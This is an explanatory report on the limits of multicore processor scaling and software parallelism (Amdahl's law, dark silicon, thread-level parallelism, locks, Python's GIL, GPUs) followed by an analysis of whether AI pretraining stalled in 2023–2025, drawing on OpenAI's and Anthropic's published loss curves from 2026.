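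S = 1 / (0.05/4 + 0.95/52) = 32.5

| Use of the 64 units | Speedup if 95% can be split | Speedup if 50% can be split |
|---|---|---|
| One core of 64 units | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 64 cores of 1 unit | 15.4 | 2.0 |
| 16 cores of 4 units | 18.3 | 3.8 |
| One core of 16 units, 48 cores of 1 unit | 32.5 | 7.4 |

The mixed chip exceeds the speedup limit of 20 for any number of small cores, because it completes the serial part four times as fast. It is also the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what programs people will run. On the half-serial program it comes close to the single huge core, while 64 small cores are hardly better than two. Hill and Marty found that a hypothetical chip able to merge all its units into one core for serial work, and separate them again afterwards, would do better still, with a speedup of 47 in the 95% case.

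Faster serial processing therefore remained valuable after the switch to multicore. Amdahl had written in 1967 that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless serial speed improves by nearly as much. In the table, a quarter of the transistors go to a core used mainly to speed up 5% of the work.

The model favors the mixed chip because it leaves out coordination overhead and assumes that the software always runs serial work on the large core. It also treats transistors as the only limit on a chip, although after 2004 power was often the tighter one.

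### Dark silicon

Hennessy (2020) notes in lecture slides that a chip's energy use rises roughly with the number of active cores, so performance has to as well, and that Amdahl's law makes this very unlikely. If 64 cores produce a speedup of 15.4, each one does useful work only about a quarter of the time.

*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) estimated how much further multicore chips could improve under both limits. "Dark silicon" is the part of a chip that must stay switched off. The study combined three models. The first projected the size, speed and power of transistors over five manufacturing generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres, using an optimistic industry roadmap and a more conservative forecast. The second used data on real processors to find the best performance a core could deliver for a given area and power. The third extended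 Amdahl's law to cover caches and memory bandwidth.

The researchers then searched for the best chip for each of 12 parallel programs from the standard PARSEC collection. The chips could have conventional cores or many simple ones like those in graphics processors, and the options included mixed designs of the kind Hill and Marty had studied. Every chip had to fit within the area and power (125 watts) of the four cores in an existing Intel processor. The researchers measured speedups against those four cores, not against a single core.

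The industry had come to expect performance to double with every generation, which would have meant a 32-fold gain. Under the optimistic roadmap, the best designs averaged 7.9 times the performance of the four-core chip, with more than half of the core area dark at 8 nanometres. Under the conservative forecast, they averaged 3.7 times. The paper's "nearly 24-fold gap" from the historical trend is the difference between 32 and 7.9. The 32-fold gain is about four times the optimistic projection and almost nine times the conservative one.

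The study emphasized power, but a shortage of parallel work was the larger cause. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), a later version of the study, says so explicitly. With the power budget raised to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than ten times as fast as on the four-core chip. With the budget kept at 125 watts and 99% of each program divisible among cores, most ran only about 15 times as fast. In the optimistic case, the best single design for the whole set had 442 cores, but 35 cores were enough for 90% of its speedup. Much of the dark area would therefore not have been useful even with more power.

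Most of the model's simplifications made multicore chips look better than they were. For example, it left out the time that threads spend coordinating, and it overestimated performance when the researchers checked it against measurements. The main exception was that it treated future cores as scaled-up versions of existing ones and ignored possible improvements in design. The results also depended on the choice of programs. When the researchers tried ray tracing, a graphics method that calculates the paths of many separate rays of light, the best chip had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark.

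Clock speeds on later chips followed the conservative forecast much more closely than the optimistic one. For a 3.06 GHz Intel processor scaled to 8 nanometres, the optimistic roadmap implied 11.78 GHz and the conservative forecast about 4.1 GHz. The fastest real chips of the early 2020s could briefly reach about 5 GHz. The study's conservative figure of 3.7 therefore applies better to real chips than its optimistic figure of 7.9, although cores also came to do more in each cycle, an improvement the model did not include.

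Core counts rose further than the predicted end of the multicore era would suggest. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) reports that servers had processors with just over ten cores in the early 2010s and that some processors had more than a hundred by the early 2020s. The study behind that prediction had not modelled server programs directly. A server handles many mostly unrelated requests, so its work grows with the number of users, as in Gustafson's version of the law. A hundred cores can be worth buying for that work even if few programs on a personal computer could use them.

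*A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) explains that power limits prevent the cores of a many-core chip from all running at full speed together, so some run more slowly or stay idle. These limits did not usually leave large areas of the chip permanently off. Designers also used part of the area for circuits that do one task efficiently and switch off when not needed. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) finds such co-processors especially in devices with tight power limits. They give up generality for efficiency. A video decoder, for example, can save a phone's battery but does not help a program that has no video to decode.

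## How slowly software came to use the extra cores

Dual-core chips reached desktop computers in 2005, but in 2010 most desktop programs still kept only one or two cores busy, even on machines with eight. Programs that serve many users at once adapted much faster. Some desktop tasks have little work that can be divided among cores, so by Amdahl's law they gain little from extra ones. Code that runs on several cores at once is also hard to write and harder to test, and in 2005 programmers had poor tools for it.

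### What Sutter expected

In 2004 Sutter warned that the "free lunch" of old programs running faster on each new machine was ending. Until then, programmers had at most needed to recompile a program to use a new chip's extra instructions. Intel was already talking about chips with 100 cores, and a single-threaded program could use at most a hundredth of such a chip.

Sutter did think of one way an unmodified program might benefit. Many people's computers were full of adware and spyware, which could run on the second core instead of slowing down the program on the first.

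Sutter compared the coming change to object-oriented programming, which organises programs around pieces of data and the operations on them. That style dates from the late 1960s but became dominant only in the 1990s. Sutter wrote that a new software technology needs "at least seven years" before it is solid enough for broad use. This was a general rule, not a prediction that multicore software would be ready in 2011. Threads had existed for decades, but only a small fraction of developers used them to make programs faster, and the languages and libraries for them were immature.

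A compiler that divided old programs automatically would have spared programmers the work. Sutter expected such compilers to help only a little, and *Software and the Concurrency Revolution*, which he wrote with James Larus, reported that the approach had not worked well in practice. Before a compiler can run two pieces of code at once, it must establish that neither changes data the other uses. This is very hard in languages such as C, where a program can reach the same place in memory by many routes. Many programs also use step-by-step methods, which leave the compiler little to divide.

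### Two threads and one counter

Suppose a website counts its visitors, and two threads each add 1 to a shared counter whenever someone arrives. Adding 1 takes three steps: the thread reads the counter, adds 1 to the value it read, and writes the result back. If the counter stands at 5 and two visitors arrive together, this can happen:

| Thread A | Thread B | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 5 | | 5 |
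| | Reads 5 | 5 |
| Adds 1, gets 6 | | 5 |
| | Adds 1, gets 6 | 5 |
| Writes 6 | | 6 |
| | Writes 6 | 6 |

The counter should now be 7, but one visitor is missing from the count. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on the timing of the threads. The six steps can happen in 20 orders. Only two of them give the right answer, the ones in which one thread finishes all three of its steps before the other starts.

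On a single core, the 18 wrong orders are rare. The core usually runs one thread for many thousands of cycles before it switches to the other, and an update disappears only if the switch comes between a read and the matching write. On two cores, the threads run at the same time, so the error is much more likely. Sutter had come across many teams whose programs passed long stress tests and ran perfectly for many customers, until one customer installed a machine with several processors and the data occasionally became corrupted. Such errors are hard to trace because the programmer can't reproduce the exact timing. A second run will probably give the right answer, and adding code to record what happens changes the timing.

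The standard remedy is a lock. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) uses the same example of a shared counter, which every thread must lock before updating so that no update gets lost. A lock adds to the program's serial work, and programmers must remember to use it. Most languages don't tie a lock to the data it protects, so if a program updates the counter in a hundred places and the programmer forgets the lock in one of them, the program still has a race.

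A program with more than one lock can stop altogether. Suppose a bank's software has a lock for each account, and a thread must hold the locks for both accounts to transfer money between them. One thread locks account 1 to move money to account 2, while another locks account 2 to move money to account 1. Each then waits for the lock the other holds, and neither can continue, a situation known as deadlock.

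The bank's programmers can prevent this by always locking the account with the lower number first. But the rule works only if everyone who writes code for the program follows it, and most programs use libraries written by other people. Two libraries that each work correctly can deadlock when a programmer combines them. *Software and the Concurrency Revolution* treats this as a fundamental problem with locks. The standard libraries of two major programming platforms, Java and .NET, ran other people's code while holding locks. Sutter and Larus thought this had caused little trouble only because few developers yet wrote programs that used locks heavily.

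### How many cores desktop programs kept busy

Researchers connected with the University of Michigan measured desktop software in 2000, 2010 and 2019. They used thread-level parallelism (TLP), the average number of cores that are busy while at least one of them is. If c₀ is the share of time when every core is idle, c₁ the share when exactly one is busy, and so on, then

TLP = (c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ + …) / (1 − c₀)

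For example, if all the cores are idle for 50% of a session, one is busy for 40% and two are busy for 10%, the TLP is (0.4 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.2. The formula leaves out idle time because a desktop computer spends much of the day waiting for input. The result is roughly the speedup over a single core during the busy periods.

The first measurements came before multicore desktop chips existed. *Automatic Monitoring for Interactive Performance and Power Reduction* (Flautner, 2001) examined 52 workloads on a machine with four separate processors, under Windows NT, Linux and BeOS. Monitoring software recorded the time whenever a processor switched threads. Most workloads had a thread-level parallelism below 1.5. Under Windows, Microsoft Word scored 1.11, Excel 1.10 and the game Quake 2 1.02. The highest scores came from a video player that programmers had parallelised by hand (3.76) and a tool that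 compiled many files at once (3.27).

A second processor still helped, though four were harder to justify. *Thread-level parallelism and interactive performance of desktop applications* (Flautner, 2000) reports that a second processor shortened the computer's response to a mouse click by 22% on average and 36% at most, out of a possible 50%. Playing music in the background lengthened response times by 14% on one processor but only 4% on two.

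Ten years later, Blake, Dreslinski and colleagues repeated the exercise with 17 programs on an eight-core Apple workstation (*Evolution of Thread-Level Parallelism in Desktop Applications*, 2010). Each core could run two threads, so the highest possible TLP was 16. A person carried out every task by hand at least five times, following a strict script.

| Type of program | Average TLP in 2010 |
|---|---|
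| Office | 1.2 |
| Music and video playback | 1.5 |
| Games | 1.6 |
| Web browsing | 2.0 |
| Image editing and 3D modelling | 2.1 |
| Video editing and conversion | 7.4 |

Blake and colleagues concluded that two or three cores were more than adequate for most programs.

The programs had plenty of threads, but most of them spent their time waiting. During one test, the web browser Firefox created 522 threads and had 38 at a time on average, yet its thread-level parallelism (TLP) was 1.5 under Windows and 2.2 under Apple's OS X. Programmers had mostly used threads to organise a program, for example by letting it redraw the screen while it worked on something else.

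Some of the lack of parallelism was due to how the software was written. On the same computer, the game Call of Duty 4 had a thread-level parallelism (TLP) of 2.1 in its Windows version and 1.2 in its OS X version. Video conversion is so easy to divide among cores that programmers had already written software to do it. The converter Handbrake processed 12.5 frames per second on two cores, 26 on four and 53 on eight. With two threads on each core it reached 75, although a bottleneck in its encoder kept it from using more than eight or nine threads on average.

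Low scores didn't always mean users were losing anything. Blake and colleagues judged that a single core was already fast enough for office programs. The main improvement in that category since 2000 came from virus scanners, which now ran on a different core, much as Sutter had imagined for spyware. TLP also excludes work that a program sends to the graphics chip. Badaboom, another video converter, scored only 1.3 but kept the graphics chip 95% busy.

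By 2019, software was making better use of several cores. *Parallelism Analysis of Prominent Desktop Applications* (Feng, Pal and colleagues, 2019) found an average TLP of 3.1 on a machine that could run 12 threads at once. The individual results from 2010 average about 2.2. Part of the increase may come from the choice of programs, because the 2019 sample included newer kinds, such as cryptocurrency mining, and Feng and colleagues noted that emerging workloads used the hardware well. Most of the programs used all 12 threads for short periods, but on average they left about three quarters of them unused even when busy.

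### Languages and libraries catch up

C++ is one of the main programming languages for fast desktop software. In 2004 its official standard did not mention threads, an omission that Sutter described as intentional. Programmers instead used each operating system's threading features, and often had to rewrite the threaded parts of a program to move it to another system.

C++ also had no rules for when one thread's writes would become visible to another. Suppose one thread stores a result and then sets a flag to show that the result is ready, while a second thread waits for the flag and then reads the result. To save time, the compiler or the processor may reorder the first thread's two writes, which makes no difference to that thread. But the second thread may then find the flag set and read an old value. A memory model is a set of rules for such cases. It lets a programmer mark the flag so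 that the writes take effect in the right order on every machine. C++11, the 2011 version of the language, added a memory model and standard threads. Java had included threads from the beginning, but its designers had to correct their mistakes over several releases.

Threads are an awkward way to divide work because the programmer has to decide how many to create and what each one will do. With a task library, the programmer marks pieces of work that can run independently, and the library assigns them to free cores. In many such libraries, a core that runs out of tasks takes some from a busier core. The same program can then use two cores or twenty without changes. Apple built such a library, Grand Central Dispatch, into OS X in 2009. Blake and colleagues thought it might help general programs such as web browsers but could not yet tell whether developers would adopt it. But a task library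 does not detect data that tasks share, so a programmer who wrongly marks two tasks as independent still gets a race.

Python, one of the most widely used languages, took much longer. Its standard version has a global interpreter lock, which lets only one thread at a time run Python code. A program that does all its calculations in Python therefore runs almost no faster with eight threads on eight cores than with one thread. The lock exists largely because of the counter problem. For each piece of data, Python counts how many places in the program refer to it, and deletes the data when the count reaches zero. If two threads changed a count at the same time and one update was lost, Python might delete data that was still in use.

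Removing the lock means making all those counts safe another way, which tends to slow down single-threaded programs. For years, Python's developers did not accept that slowdown. The delay was easier to tolerate because programmers who needed more speed could run several copies of Python side by side, each with its own lock, or call C libraries that did the heavy calculation outside the lock.

In 2023 the Python Steering Council accepted a plan to make Python's global interpreter lock optional. Its *PEP 703 (Making the Global Interpreter Lock Optional in CPython) acceptance* set out three phases and deliberately kept the details vague. The first, described in Python's *PEP 779* (2025), was an experimental "free-threaded" version without the lock, which came with Python 3.13 in 2024, almost twenty years after the first dual-core desktop chips. The council approved the second phase in June 2025,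 and Donghee announced on its behalf in *PEP 779* that the free-threaded version of Python 3.14 would lose its experimental label. The third phase would make free threading the default, which Donghee described as "still undecided".

By 2026, free-threaded Python was easy to get but not yet the usual choice. According to Python's *macOS* documentation, revised that July, the version 3.15 installer adds a free-threaded copy alongside the regular one by default. The documentation also warns that single-threaded programs run somewhat slower on that copy and that packages containing compiled code may not be ready for it. Loading one that isn't can turn the lock back on. Dev Newsletter's *State of Python 2026* (2026) puts the single-thread slowdown at less than 10% on common platforms, down from about 40% in version 3.13, and reports speedups of about 3.1 times for multithreaded calculations. It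 identifies incompatible packages as the main obstacle. The core developers can remove the lock from Python itself, but thousands of other people maintain the packages.

### Where the change was easy

Multiprocessor machines were already common among servers in 2000, because each user who connects brings separate work. In Flautner's measurements, a database called Cloudscape had a TLP of 1.11 with one client program sending it requests, 1.59 with two and 2.26 with four, with no change to the software.

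*Software and the Concurrency Revolution* called concurrency a "solved problem" for many server programs, though one that could still take great effort. A web server runs thousands of copies of the same code for different visitors. The copies mostly use different data, and they usually share the rest through a database. The database groups related changes into transactions, so that a money transfer either happens completely or not at all, and no other user sees it half finished. A small number of specialists write the code that makes this safe, so other programmers can write the code for one visitor as if there were no others.

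Search engines are even easier to split across cores, because separate searches only read the same index and need no coordination. Desktop programs usually do a modest amount of work for one person, so the programmer has to divide a single job into pieces that share data in complicated ways. A company's server software could therefore gain from multicore chips fairly soon, while its desktop programs hardly changed.

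### Graphics chips and neural networks

Graphics offered even more parallel work. A picture on a screen has a million or more pixels, and *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) notes that independent threads do most of the work of computing their colours. Graphics chips therefore have many simple cores and hold far more threads than they can run at once, so that when some threads are waiting for memory, the chip can run others. Each thread is slow, but together they do a great deal of work.

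Early graphics chips could do little except draw. Nvidia's first GeForce chip had a fixed sequence of drawing steps. The Nvidia card that Blake and colleagues tested ten years later had 240 programmable cores. In 2007 Nvidia had released CUDA, a system that let programmers use such cores for other calculations, but few desktop programs used them this way at first. In the 2010 tests, only games and programs built for CUDA made heavy use of the graphics chip. In 2019 Feng and colleagues still found the graphics chip more powerful than most programs needed.

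Neural networks, which include language models, suit these chips very well. A network is made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To compute one output, the chip multiplies every input by a parameter and adds up the products. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 16.8 million multiplications, and no output depends on another. Training also processes many examples at once, so with 256 examples the layer has about a million separate outputs to compute.

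Some steps in training a neural network must still run in order, because each layer needs the results of the one before and each adjustment to the parameters starts from the previous adjustment. But each step contains enough divisible work to keep a large chip busy. Larger networks have more work in each step, which fits Gustafson's observation that people run bigger jobs on bigger machines.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a network on two Nvidia graphics cards and won ImageNet, a leading image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. Graphics chips soon became the field's standard hardware. Another reason the pretraining of language models divides well across many cores is that the whole text is available in advance, so the model can practise predicting every token in a passage at the same time. When it writes an answer, it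 has to produce each token before it can start on the next.

The ideas behind neural networks were decades old, and the first graphics chips were not designed for them. Sutter's essay names compilation as an almost ideal parallel task but does not mention neural networks. Someone who judged parallel hardware in 2004 by the programs people ran then would have missed what became one of its most valuable uses. *Accelerated Architectures Create Programming Opportunities* (2018), a column from the IEEE Computer Society, calls the original switch to multicore unsuccessful, which is too harsh for servers but fits much of the desktop evidence. It says the approach was sound but needed a deeper change in chip architecture, for which software was still incomplete in 2018.

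### Which firms fell behind

Measurements of TLP don't show whether slow software mattered to the people who paid for it. Thompson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to find out in a preliminary draft, *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, using the productivity of Swedish firms between 2001 and 2007.

The study relies on the switch to multicore chips having been a surprise. In spring 2002 Intel was still telling developers that its technology could reach 10 GHz, so firms had no reason to choose software to suit multicore chips. Once the chips arrived, firms with parallel software should have gained more from new computers than firms without it. Any difference in growth between the two groups that appeared only after that would probably be due to the chips.

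Thompson obtained lists of the software in use at 6,600 Swedish workplaces from a market research company. Thompson also surveyed about 300 computer scientists on how parallel each type of software was, and roughly 20% replied. Each workplace's score was the average rating of its software. Thompson measured productivity as total factor productivity, which compares a firm's sales with the labour, capital and materials it uses, and tested whether its growth had changed more between 2002–2003 and 2005–2007 at firms with more parallel software.

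Before 2005, firms with more and less parallel software had similar productivity and similar growth. Over the whole period, productivity grew 2.5 percentage points more in the third of firms with the most parallel software than in the third with the least, and all of the difference appeared after multicore chips came out. A test that set the switch in 2002 instead showed no such effect, so a long-standing difference between industries is a less likely explanation.

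The draft also describes the film studio DreamWorks, which had been doubling the computing power behind each new Shrek film. By 2008, after several years without faster cores, it had decided on an expensive rewrite of large parts of its animation software, which improved overall performance by 70%. Other firms had to wait for their suppliers to rewrite their programs, and the gains could still be modest. The multicore version of Stata, a statistics package, ran its typical command only 2.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one. One common calculation ran 6.5 times as fast, but another, in which each step depends on earlier ones, ran only 1.2 times as fast.

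The size of the estimated effect is a reason for caution. Thompson cites a figure that firms spent about 4% of their revenue on information technology. By the usual accounting, even doubling the effectiveness of all that technology would raise a firm's productivity by only about 3%. A gap of 2.5 points within three years of the first dual-core desktop chips is therefore surprisingly large, unless computing is worth much more to firms than it costs.

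The measure of parallel software is also rough. It counts every type of program equally, whether the whole staff uses it all day or one person opens it once a month. The ratings describe software at the time of the survey, because the experts could not recall how parallel it had been in 2004. The experts rated compilers as less parallel than accounting programs, yet a programmer can run many compilers at once, as Flautner's result of 3.27 showed. Complete accounts were available for only about 35% of the sample. Random errors like these would normally hide an effect rather than create one, but they make its size uncertain.

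According to MIT's summary, a later version, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), reaches the same main conclusion, that firms whose software was ill-suited to multicore chips benefited much less from later improvements in hardware. Both versions compare firms with one another, so they can't show how much all firms lost when single cores stopped improving at the old rate. The Swedish data also end in 2007, before most software companies had time to adapt.

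## Whether pretraining stalled as clock speed did

Pretraining slowed between 2023 and 2025, but for different reasons than clock speed did. In those years AI companies put only slightly more computation into their leading models, and OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved. In 2026 the loss began to fall again, much faster than before.

People who said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled meant different things. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, distinguishes three meanings. The scaling law may have broken, so that extra computation no longer lowered the loss as expected. Companies may have stopped adding computation. Or each tenfold increase in computation may have brought less practical benefit than it used to. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a company might stop adding computation while the scaling law still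 held.

For pretraining, the scaling law has roughly the form

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss and C is the computation used for training, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Researchers estimate A and α by training a series of smaller models. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose a model's loss is 0.40 above the irreducible loss E, and every tenfold increase in computation removes a tenth of that excess. After three increases, the excess falls to 0.36, 0.324 and then 0.292. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and reduces the loss by slightly less, even though the scaling law holds throughout. A disappointing large model is therefore weak evidence that the law no longer holds.

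### From Orion to GPT-5

In November 2024, newspapers reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In a policy paper, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that planned AI laws in the United States, Europe and China largely assumed that more pretraining was the way to make models more capable, just as evidence was growing that this approach might be "hitting a wall".

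OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The estimates Ord uses put its training computation at about ten times that of GPT-4, but OpenAI was disappointed with the model and soon withdrew it. In Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, says this was probably because OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

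OpenAI's more successful models of the time did not depend on new pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis, the company built its reasoning models o1 and o3 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Anyone who followed only OpenAI's best models would therefore have seen little progress in pretraining, whether or not further progress was possible.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably used less computation than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the last, and Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

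Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods for training reasoning models, which made tripling the computation used after pretraining at least as useful as tripling pretraining itself. Until late 2024, developers had typically used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for everything after it, so tripling the later stage added very little to the total.

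In an example from Epoch AI, a developer might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the reasoning methods, the developer could get equal performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training, which cuts the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving in pretraining as a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

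OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, given that Anthropic was ahead in coding and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. The methods needed a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and training material that OpenAI did not yet have.

These comparisons count only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Much of that computation went into experiments.

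### Chips, serving costs and text

A shortage of chips explains part of the pause. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000, and probably more. According to Transformer, the run would have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months. OpenAI needed the same chips to answer its users' questions and to run experiments. Most companies also had no single data centre large enough, and spreading a run over several sites is less efficient.

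The earlier pace was very hard to sustain anyway. Releasing a model with a hundred times more training computation every two years requires ten times more computing capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years still requires almost five times more each year. Companies were buying chips quickly in 2025, but not fast enough for either schedule.

Large models are also expensive to run after training. Each token takes more arithmetic, and the chips have to hold more parameters in memory. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, links the timing of larger models to the arrival of hardware that can serve them to all of a company's users. Nesov expects Google and Anthropic to have such hardware, Google's Ironwood chips, in 2026–2027. OpenAI, which relies more on Nvidia, may have to wait for a system that will not be widely installed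 until 2029.

Ord accepts that pretraining stalled partly because companies could not afford to serve very large models. Epoch AI is less sure how much this expense affected GPT-5, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model would have been cheap to run and kept some of the benefit.

The third proposed cause was a shortage of good text. In December 2024, Nesov estimated that the shortage would not seriously interfere with training until runs reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov's figure for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5, at ten times that, was still about 30 times below the threshold. Developers can also train on the same text several times. But the estimate concerns the amount of text more than its quality. Ord suspects that companies had already trained on all the available books, and that the text they added therefore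 came increasingly from sources such as Reddit comments, and the models learned less from it.

Chips and serving costs seem the better explanation for 2025. If a shortage of text had been the main obstacle, waiting for new data centres would not have helped companies much. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, says in Transformer's article that pretraining "isn't dead" and will return once the cheap gains from reasoning methods run down. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the computation for those methods could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

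### The loss curves of 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge pretraining by the finished models, which also reflected everything developers did after pretraining. Then Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Pachocki also proposed capping loss as a safety measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses that proposal.

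GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average, and GPT-4 about 40% (both geometric averages). An unreleased OpenAI model has reached a loss of 0.732, or a probability of 48%, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

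Progress between these points was very uneven. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post about the data on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a lower loss. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it. The earlier rate overstates how fast loss fell between GPT-4 and the break, because most of the fall before the break came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, loss fell by less than 0.01 a year. The later rate comes from less than a year of data, so a few more models could change it considerably.

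Some of the flat stretch may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. Tokens 2% longer would add about 0.018 to the loss of an equally good model, about three times the recorded fall between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the curve understates progress in 2024. This change would not explain the steep fall in 2026, unless the company changed tokenizers again.

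Ord has a different worry, that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the test material. That material is code, and companies have been training their models on more code, so the loss could fall faster on it than on other text. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample is small.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on the first point. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and measured how well the pretrained models behind them predicted web text, code and other material too recent to have been in their training data. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, so measuring loss on code made little difference to the results. OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the developers of these models did, but the finding makes it less likely that code alone explains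 the acceleration.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) added a second company's data on December 4, when it published Anthropic's loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Loss falls over time at both companies. The drop is particularly large for the November model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

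Anthropic's progress was uneven too. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, have almost the same loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic also tests on its own code, so Ord's doubt applies to both curves. The steep drop at the end of Anthropic's curve comes from a single model, and the company's next few models will show whether its loss has begun to fall faster.

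Neither curve tests the scaling law directly, because both plot loss against dates. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot with training computation on the horizontal axis instead. GPT-4.5 offers a partial test, since it used about ten times GPT-4's computation. Its loss was 0.876, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4, so extra computation still helped. But two models are too few to show whether the loss fell by as much as the law predicted, especially since OpenAI had probably also changed its data and model design. Ord does not argue that the law broke and would not be surprised if it had held without a kink.

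### More computation or better use of it

Companies increased training computation more slowly after GPT-4. Ord estimates that the annual increase for leading models fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. The largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they often did not produce the best models. xAI's Grok 4, for instance, used more computation than its rivals but did not clearly surpass them.

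It is less clear that much larger runs caused the fall in loss in 2026. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that a new generation of models, including Anthropic's Mythos, was on the way, and that better or larger pretraining was a substantial reason for its improvement. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt speculates that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total computing power. That would be about 50 times Nesov's figure for GPT-4.

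In December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, said that people usually overestimate these numbers. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. He did not say this of every model, so Mythos could be an exception. But he has direct knowledge of the training runs, while Greenblatt was inferring their size from outside, and Greenblatt's figure, ten times McCandlish's limit for most models, now looks too high.

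A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is only about five times as large as GPT-4's. If Anthropic's leading models used less than that more than three years after GPT-4, their training computation less than doubled each year, and most of the improvement in their pretraining must have come from using computation better.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't separate spending on larger runs from spending on research. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. This suggests research contributed a good deal at OpenAI too.

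In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out where such gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing the models by their loss would have been unfair, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data.

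Switching from the 2019 text to the better 2025 text cut the computation needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of 12.0. Better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years. That is equivalent to nearly doubling the available computation every year without adding any chips.

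The data changed over that period. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their creators used trained models to select the text most likely to improve performance.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶, and the balance may well be different for large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the training text carefully, while a large model can learn from the good text though much of the rest is mediocre. Strict filtering can even harm a large model, because the developer then has to repeat the remaining text many times.

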